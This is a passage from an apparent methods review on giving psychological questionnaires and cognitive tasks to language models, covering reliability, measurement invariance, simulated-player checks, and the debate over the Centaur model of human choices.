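Researchers can also reverse the scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree". *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) tests both directions. Comparing the answers can distinguish a model that tends to choose the number 4, which will answer 4 both times, from one that tends to agree, which will switch from 4 to 2.

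Reversing the scale for the whole questionnaire removes neither a preference for a number nor a preference for agreeing. A model that always answers 4 would then disagree with every item, and score 2 instead of 4 on the ordinary ones. When Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale, consistency still depended heavily on the share of reverse-worded items. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, but have not tested this. That should cancel a preference for a number, since five of ten ordinary items would score 4 and the other five would score 2. A preference for agreeing would remain, because a model that always agrees would answer 4 on one half and 2 on the other, and so score 4 on all ten.

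In a forced-choice questionnaire, the model chooses between two statements instead of rating each one separately. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) paired equally flattering statements and asked models which one fitted better, and by how much. Across nine models, this greatly reduced flattering answers compared with ordinary rating scales.

### Paraphrases and refusals

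Paraphrasing makes it harder for a model to recall published items, but it can change the scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) presented the same items with three equivalent prompts and got significantly different personality scores from the same model. Salecha and colleagues found that paraphrasing had little effect on how much scores shifted between small and large batches, which is consistent with paraphrasing changing the scores themselves. Using several wordings and reporting the spread of scores would show how much a profile depends on the wording.

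Some items need more than a paraphrase because they assume a body or feelings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote statements about the respondent as statements about the advice a model gives. An item about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. Others, such as "I sweat when anxious", had no equivalent, and only 155 of 260 statements remained. The new items measure how a model tends to give advice, so human averages for the original questionnaire no longer apply. The researchers instead wrote scenarios based on the new statements and had ten people judge each one.

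Researchers also need a rule for scoring refusals. Sühr and colleagues recorded every missing answer as 3, the middle of the scale. If a model answers 5 to six ordinary items and refuses four, this rule gives an average of 4.2, while leaving out the refusals gives 5. O'Malley repeated refused questions until the model gave a number. If the model refuses mainly when it would have reported severe symptoms, this method understates their average severity. Reporting the number of refusals for each item would at least show which items this might have affected.

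Item wording may affect how often models refuse to answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites a refusal rate of nearly 30% for standard human questionnaires. In that study, which used new items about observable behaviour, no model refused more than 0.1% of the time. The two results also come from different models and prompts, so the new wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

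### Does the human trait structure survive?

Factor analysis groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. When people answer a good Big Five questionnaire, its items form five groups, one for each trait. To see whether the same happens with language models, Sühr and colleagues had three models complete the 60-item BFI-2 while playing 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga. The items did not form five clean groups for any of the models.

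They also measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. The table shows the results when earlier answers stayed in the prompt:

| | Alpha | Fit with one factor per trait | Fit with three sub-scales per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

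With one factor per trait, the structure also fits people's answers poorly, and the fit for GPT-4 is almost the same. Dividing each trait into three sub-scales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, brings the human answers close to an acceptable fit but makes GPT-4's fit worse. Llama 2 has the highest alpha but the worst fit with one factor per trait, so internal consistency is no evidence that a model's answers have the human structure. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three models on two questionnaires and also concluded that the tests don't measure similar constructs in people and models.

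More recent models do better when they have detailed information about real people to imitate. In one experiment in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups whichever type of information it received. But measurement invariance requires the links between items and traits to have the same strength as in humans, and no model achieved this. Even a perfect match would show that a model can reproduce differences between the people it imitates, not that the model itself has five traits.

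### Screening the answers first

Clinical psychologists check for careless, exaggerated or overly favourable answers before they interpret a personality profile. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes doing the same with models, but tests the idea on confidence reports rather than personality ratings. Twenty models answered 524 test items. After most answers, they decided whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. A model failed the screening if, for example, it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones.

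Four models failed the screening, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 14 of the other 16, decisions to keep an answer were significantly related to the answer being right. The screening itself partly produces this contrast, because a model that withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones cannot show a positive relation. The screening also did not flag a simulated player that kept 80% of its answers at random, so it detects extreme habits better than mild ones.

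Personality items have no right answers, so a researcher would need other checks. Pairs of opposite items can reveal agreement bias, and repeated items can reveal random answers. Statements too flattering to be true of anyone could reveal a model that always presents itself well. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, five models gave the same rating 300 times, and even a minimal check would have removed them.

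### A questionnaire written for models

A questionnaire written for humans may give misleading results because the traits it measures don't describe how models differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 rating items produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted them best. The same factors appeared when Contreras split the runs in half, and each had an alpha of at least 0.93.

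To compare these self-reports with behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers. The table shows how well the models' self-reports agreed with those ratings:

| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 |
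| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings is 0.09. With only 25 models, each estimate is imprecise, and even the correlation for verbosity could be zero. Because the human ratings are noisy, a perfect questionnaire could have reached only 0.55 to 0.78. But the behaviour was visible to others, since ratings by people and by three language models had an average correlation of 0.51. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet self-reports did not predict it at all. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded.

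Agreement bias is unlikely to explain the gap, because ordinary and reverse-worded items gave similar scores on most factors. The question format may explain part of it. Contreras also wrote 60 items in which the model chose what it would do in a described situation. The models' rankings on these items were almost unrelated to their rankings on the rating items for the same topics (average correlation −0.07).

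Using another language model to check a questionnaire can hide such a gap. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who relied on the first figure would have thought the scale worked fairly well.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Questionnaires take little effort to run, and some results support their use. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) varied the instructions and the described personality, then checked whether two inventories gave matching results. According to Contreras, this line of work found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest models, and the described personalities also changed the text the models wrote.

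Predicting models' choices from their self-reports has been harder. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-reports with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Instructions to be agreeable strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly found that models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended impulsive actions when giving advice.

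Broad traits predict specific behaviour weakly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) therefore also used items about the exact behaviour in each task, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, these items correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across three tasks (0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game). The best Big Five traits reached about 0.07. In people, stated intentions typically correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

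The correlation of 0.40 shows how well self-reports track changes within one model as its settings and instructions vary. It doesn't show that a questionnaire can identify the most cautious of several models, which is closer to what Contreras tested. The model could also read its questionnaire answers when it began the task, and may have acted consistently with them. When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but partly remained for honesty.

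It also held for implicit bias, a fourth task, but in the opposite direction from what the items suggest. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more of them. The results also varied between models. In the same-conversation test, the average correlation across all four tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before using a questionnaire in place of a behavioural test, a researcher would need to compare the two on the same model and behaviour, in separate conversations.

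## Checking whether the adapted test measures the same thing

Suppose a group of people and a group of models play two slot machines for 100 trials. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%, but the odds swap without warning after trial 50. Psychologists call this reversal learning. The people all stay with a machine after a win and change after a loss. Whichever machine they are on, this gives them an 80% chance of choosing the better one next, except on the first trial and just after the swap, so on average they choose the better machine on 79% of trials. The models all choose machine 1 for the first 71 trials and machine 2 for the other 29. They choose the better machine on 50 + 29 trials, which is also 79%.

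The people recover from the swap after one trial, while the models need 21, but a researcher who calls this score "flexibility" would conclude that the two groups are equally flexible. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct in its name. It is poor here because players also get a higher score for staying put after bad luck.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups, so that researchers can compare their scores. A simple version treats each score as

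score = a + b × construct + noise

and requires a and b to be the same in both groups. In the example, b differs. A model that noticed the swap one trial sooner would gain a point, while the people have almost nothing left to gain. Unequal values of a also cause trouble. If a written trial history adds 10 points to every model's score, a model and a person who both score 79% aren't equally flexible.

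Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires both values to match before researchers compare the averages of people and models. Rating scales also need matching thresholds, the points at which respondents move from one answer to the next. When Sühr and colleagues gave models the BFI-2, the answers did not meet even the weaker requirement that items group into the same traits as they do in people.

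Testing for invariance requires many respondents who differ from one another, and a hundred runs of one model do not provide them. The five checks below need less data. None proves invariance, but each can reveal a particular reason why equal scores might not mean the same thing.

### Give people the adapted version

The researcher gives people the model's version of the task, with the same text, option names, number of trials and written history, then compares their average score with the model's and with people's average on the original task. Suppose people score 76% on the original task and 60% on the adapted one, and a model scores 58% on the adapted one (invented values). The model seems to be 18 points behind people when its score is compared with theirs on the original task, but 16 of those points come from the adaptation.

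Wu and colleagues did this for 15 of their experiments, but most studies rely on older human results. De Langis and colleagues compared their models' card sorting with that of people who looked at real or drawn cards and took about a second to respond. Someone who had to read a description of each card would be slower and might make more mistakes, so part of the gap between people and models could come from presenting the cards as text.

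This check can rule out the new format as the cause of a difference, but it can't show that people and models solve the task the same way. The two groups in the reversal example took exactly the same test.

### Change one feature at a time, or cross the changes

A researcher who has made five changes to a task can undo them one at a time, which takes six versions including the starting point. Testing every combination takes 32 versions (2⁵), which is worthwhile when the changes interact. In the horizon task, for example, GPT-3 favoured the familiar option only when the options were investment funds named with letters. A researcher who started with numbered casino machines and changed one feature at a time would have tried numbered funds and lettered machines, and missed the effect. The August 2026 experiments on recognition included every combination for the same reason.

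It helps to write down beforehand which changes to the test should affect the score. A new cover story shouldn't affect directed exploration, but the number of choices left should. Lin cites a false-belief test on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the correct answer presumably changed too. A model that kept giving the old answer would show this drop, so unchanged answers would be a sign of a problem here.

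If a researcher changes an irrelevant feature of the test and the score stays the same, they can rule out that feature as an explanation for the score. Any features they didn't vary remain possible explanations.

### Run simulated players through the task

Before testing a model, a researcher can write short programs that follow known strategies and give them the adapted task. If two very different strategies get the same score, the score can't distinguish them in models either. The table does this for the reversal task, and for a shortened version that keeps only the first 50 trials:

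| Strategy | Score over 100 trials | Score over the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always choose machine 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Stay after a win, change after a loss | 79% | 79% |
| Change from machine 1 to machine 2, but 21 trials late | 79% | 100% |

The short version ends before the odds swap, so the most rigid players score highest. Even the full version doesn't separate the last two strategies, but counting the trials a player needs to settle on the newly better machine would. Parameter recovery applies the same check to scores that come from a fitted formula.

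Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used simulated players to examine a different score, which measures how well a model predicts each choice in a replay. They generated 32 runs of this reversal task with a standard learning formula, then fitted a repetition model, which doesn't use payouts and predicts that the player will repeat the last choice. It predicted the simulated players' choices reasonably well.

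For example, suppose a player changes machines once in 100 trials, and the repetition model always gives a repeat a probability of 0.9. Of its 99 predictions, 98 have a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and one has a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. The average loss is 0.13, far better than the 0.69 for guessing, even though the model failed on the one trial the task is designed to produce. In the study, the repetition model did not adapt to the swap at all when it made its own choices.

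### Vary the prompt and record the probabilities

De Langis and colleagues automated this check in CognitivEval, the framework they used for their card-sorting test. GPT-4o writes three paraphrases of the instructions, and a program combines each with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capitalization, which gives 30 prompts. For each prompt, CognitivEval records the model's answer and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

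De Langis and colleagues used it to replicate five classic experiments, counting the two digit-span tasks separately, on six open models from 2024. The human figures come from earlier studies:

| Experiment | Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Work out a changing rule from feedback | 27–44% correct; 31–50% of answers followed the previous rule | 70–80% correct; about two trials to find a new rule |
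| Flanker | Classify the middle letter of a string | Nearly perfect if the other letters call for the same answer, about 40–60% if they don't | 93–96% if they don't |
| Forward digit span | Repeat a list of digits | Nearly perfect at 50 digits | 7 digits |
| Backward digit span | Repeat it in reverse | 11–20 digits for most models | 5 digits |
| False memory | Say whether a word was in lists read earlier | 68–100% correct on words that fit a list's theme but weren't in it | 30% correct on such words |

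The false-memory lists include words such as "bed" and "dream" but leave out "sleep", which people often remember seeing anyway. As in the digit-span tasks, the models could still read the lists in the prompt when they answered.

Probabilities can reveal changes that accuracy hides. For answers of several tokens, CognitivEval uses perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A model that gives three correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. The perplexity would be 1 if all three probabilities were 1. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate at reversing lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but its perplexity was higher at 30.

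The prompt also affected whether Qwen2-7B or Llama 3.1 8B looked better, so a study with a single prompt could have reported either as more capable. In 16% of the cases where one model led by at least 10 percentage points with one prompt, the other led by at least 10 points with a different prompt.

Repeating an identical prompt would not have revealed this, so *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) calls for rephrased tests or comparisons between related items.

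Even thirty different prompts can share the same flaw. In the flanker task, the models' 40–60% accuracy is about what guessing would give, since there are two possible answers. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as possible difficulty in ignoring the other letters, but note that the models may not have understood which letter was in the centre. Paraphrasing the request doesn't separate these explanations. Marking the middle letter with brackets would, because a model that can't ignore the other letters should still fail.

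### Remove or contradict the instructions

One check is to give the model the task with the full instructions, with no instructions, and with instructions that call for different behaviour. In a bandit task, for example, the changed instructions could be to win as little as possible, and a model that follows them should start choosing the machine with the lower average payout. If its choices stay the same, something other than the instructions is producing them, perhaps the option names or a tendency to repeat earlier answers.

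Removing the instructions is a weaker test than contradicting them, because a list of slot machines and dollar payouts makes the goal fairly obvious. A person who saw only the list would probably also try to win. Some of the best-known uses of this check concern Centaur, which researchers trained on the human transcripts in *Psych-101*.

### How well Centaur predicts people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict participants' responses in psychology experiments. They trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

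They then tested it on experiments that were missing from the training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets, where *Psych-101* contains only spaceships. Another was a bandit with three options, where *Psych-101* has bandits with two options or more than three. A third was a set of logic problems from a law-school admission test. In every case, people had already taken the changed version, so the comparison used human data from the same task. The table shows the average of −ln p for the human responses, where lower is better:

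| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logic) | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, for what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised formulas. Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than those formulas in all but one experiment. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), also reports that people responded more slowly when the model's predictions were less certain. An equation based on this uncertainty explained 58% of the variance in nearly four million response times, compared with 40% when it used Llama's uncertainty.

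All these results come from replays, so Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own. In the horizon task it scored about the same as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar amount of directed exploration, which GPT-3 had lacked. In the two-step task, its runs ranged from pure planning to pure habit, as people's do.

### What Centaur may have learned instead

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can learn these patterns without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu tested for this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by removing either the task description or the earlier choices from the prompt. Centaur still beat the psychologists' formulas on some tasks without the description, and it did worse than the formulas on others without the earlier choices.

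Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the formulas on all four tasks.
- With a false instruction to answer J every time, it also beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the person's earlier choices, it beat them on two.

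Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. Their strongest evidence is the result with only the choices left, since nothing in that prompt describes a task. The other two results are easier to explain without that conclusion. With the instructions removed, the transcript of one task still mentions trees, gardens and points. And Centaur is meant to predict what the person in the transcript will do, so once that person has pressed other keys a few times, it should predict those keys despite an instruction to press J.

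On all four tasks, Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original prompts than with any of the altered ones. Liu and Ding accept that the model is sensitive to context and say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut explanation on a wider range of tasks. They trained 14 smaller models on *Psych-101* and removed different kinds of information from the prompts of 27 experiments. One version kept the sentences and the person's choices but replaced the specific stimuli and outcomes with generic text. By the researchers' measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned. It also made their predictions worse than guessing. The order of trials mattered only in a task where earlier responses determined what came next.

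Choice history alone therefore can't account for these models' accuracy. But the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that their predictions remained confident on prompts unlike any they had trained on, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar text. The same problem affects Liu and Ding's tests, where it would make Centaur look more dependent on context than it is. Both sets of results fit a model that uses both the task information and patterns in the choices.

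Oh and Gobet found a clearer limit on how well trained models generalise to new experiments. On familiar experiments, all 14 trained models predicted people's behaviour better than the best untrained model in the study, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside *Psych-101*. The trained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones generalised better, so the result may not apply fully to the larger Centaur.

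Centaur's independent play is also in dispute. In the reversal task, Namazova and colleagues found that it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never changed machines, and in others its choices hovered around 50%. Llama predicted the simulated learner less well than Centaur did, but its own choices reversed more clearly. In the horizon task, Centaur did not show the effect that having more choices left has on people. This appears to contradict the result from Centaur's developers, but the two teams used different measures. The developers compared total winnings and a fitted weight for information, while Namazova and colleagues plotted how often each choice was the better one. Analysing the same runs with both methods would show whether the measures explain the disagreement.

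Even a perfect match with human answers would not show how Centaur produces its own. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like process from human-like output. They described the two-step task's structure to other language models without training them on it, and some predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Science* (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people and respond faster than humans can.

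*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises *Psych-101* as a resource but argues that predicting behavior successfully doesn't explain it. Centaur's developers present prediction as a first step, and their paper gives an example of how it could lead to an explanation. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. The developers first tried a simple rule, which picks the product with more positive ratings and uses the best expert to break ties. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule missed, in which people had followed a better expert against the majority. The developers then replaced the rule with one that weighs both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, and it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The new rule provided the explanation, after Centaur had helped them find the choices that the old rule missed.

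### When a score can carry a human name

Löhn and colleagues take a strict position. They argue that a test validated on people has to go through validation again before its scores mean anything for models. They derived seven requirements from professional standards for psychological testing and applied them to 25 studies from 2022 and 2023. The table counts the studies at each level. "Some effort" includes studies that ran a check and found a problem:

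| Requirement | Meaning | Not mentioned | Discussed only | Some effort | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores are stable when the test is repeated or rephrased | 6 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Validity | Evidence links the score to the construct | 5 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Suitability | The model can handle the test's format | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Non-disclosure | The test isn't in the training data | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
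| Validity for all models | There is evidence for every model in a comparison | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Validity of translations | Each language version has its own evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Transparent use | Others can see the prompts, settings and scoring | 2 | 2 | 21 | 0 |

Researchers in 18 of the 25 studies did not try to test validity, although 13 of those 18 studies discussed the need for it. Binz and Schulz's study of GPT-3 is one of the 13. Transparency was much more common, probably because publishing a prompt is easier than showing what a score means.

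Lin argues that how much evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers needs to show that it agrees with human coders. One who describes the model's own behaviour also needs to show that the test is reliable and measures the intended construct. Comparing the scores of people and models requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Presenting a model as an account of the human mind requires all of this, plus experiments that intervene on the model's internal workings. By this standard, Centaur's predictive scores support using it to forecast choices much better than they support treating it as a theory of cognition.

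On a more permissive, behavioural view, scores can be useful descriptions of models even if nobody has shown that they reflect a human construct. Yax and Palminteri propose a Bayesian framework for inferring properties from behaviour that makes no assumption about what kind of system produced it. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how such an inference can work. Suppose a player explores deliberately with a prior probability of 50%, and a deliberate explorer picks the less familiar machine 90% of the time in a certain test. If other players do so only 10% of the time, picking it raises the probability of deliberate exploration to

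(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

A model might pick the same machine because it favours the letter J or recognises the experiment. If such causes raise the 10% to 60%, the result is only 0.60, and the same behaviour is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Swapping the letters or rewriting the story can lower the 60%, which strengthens the inference without requiring the model to resemble a person.

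The problem with the behavioural view is that readers who see a high score labelled "risk-taking" will expect the model to take risks elsewhere. That expectation may be wrong, since self-reports from personality questionnaires have often failed to predict what models do. A narrower name, such as "average pumps in the text balloon task", avoids creating this expectation but is less informative.

Löhn and colleagues instead call for constructs defined specifically for language models. Contreras's questionnaire about disclaimers, refusals and similar habits is one attempt. Such a test has no human wording to remove, but its results can't be compared with a human average. It still needs validation, since self-reports on Contreras's questionnaire were only weakly related to behaviour. As a middle course, Lin suggests keeping the theoretical core of the human construct, dropping wording that only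 makes sense for people, and asking about outputs that others can observe.

### Reporting what changed

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 items that studies should report, including the exact model version and date of access, the settings and number of runs, whether trials shared a conversation, the full prompts, and any processing of the answers. A panel of 68 experts rated the candidate items, and 80 voted on a revised list. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included.

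Whether the training data might contain test material did not reach that threshold and became an optional item, as did the reasons for the prompt's design. Both are essential for an adapted psychology experiment. The checklist also covers many other uses of language models, so it has no item on how a task differs from the human original. Researchers could complete all 14 items without mentioning that they had cut the number of trials.

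A separate table can record those differences, like the one below for CogBench's balloon task. "Done" marks a step that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, and "to do" marks one that a researcher could add.

| Original feature | Change | Reason | Likely effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon that grows on the screen | Text; the printed question omits the number of pumps so far | None given | If the real prompts omit it too, the model sees the same text before each pump and may always inflate or never | To do: inspect the prompts from a full run, add the count and compare scores |
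| Balloon colours | Letters A, B and C | Biases towards certain letters | Removes the associations of colours, but a letter preference can still affect single runs | Done: shuffled letters. To do: compare scores by letter |
| 30 balloons per colour in the 2002 study (CogBench gives 15) | 10 per type | Context limits | Fewer bursts to learn from and noisier scores | To do: run simulated players through both lengths |
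| Score: average pumps on unburst balloons | Average attempts on all balloons | Some models always inflate | On the 128-pump balloon, a player who always plans 30 pumps scores 26.6 instead of 30 | To do: rescore the human data in the same way |
| Separate actions for inflating and stopping | The numbers 0 and 1 | None given | A preference for one number looks like an attitude to risk | To do: swap the numbers in half the runs |
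| The player remembers earlier balloons | Written trial history | The model keeps nothing between calls | An exact record makes learning easier | To do: give people the text version with the history in view |
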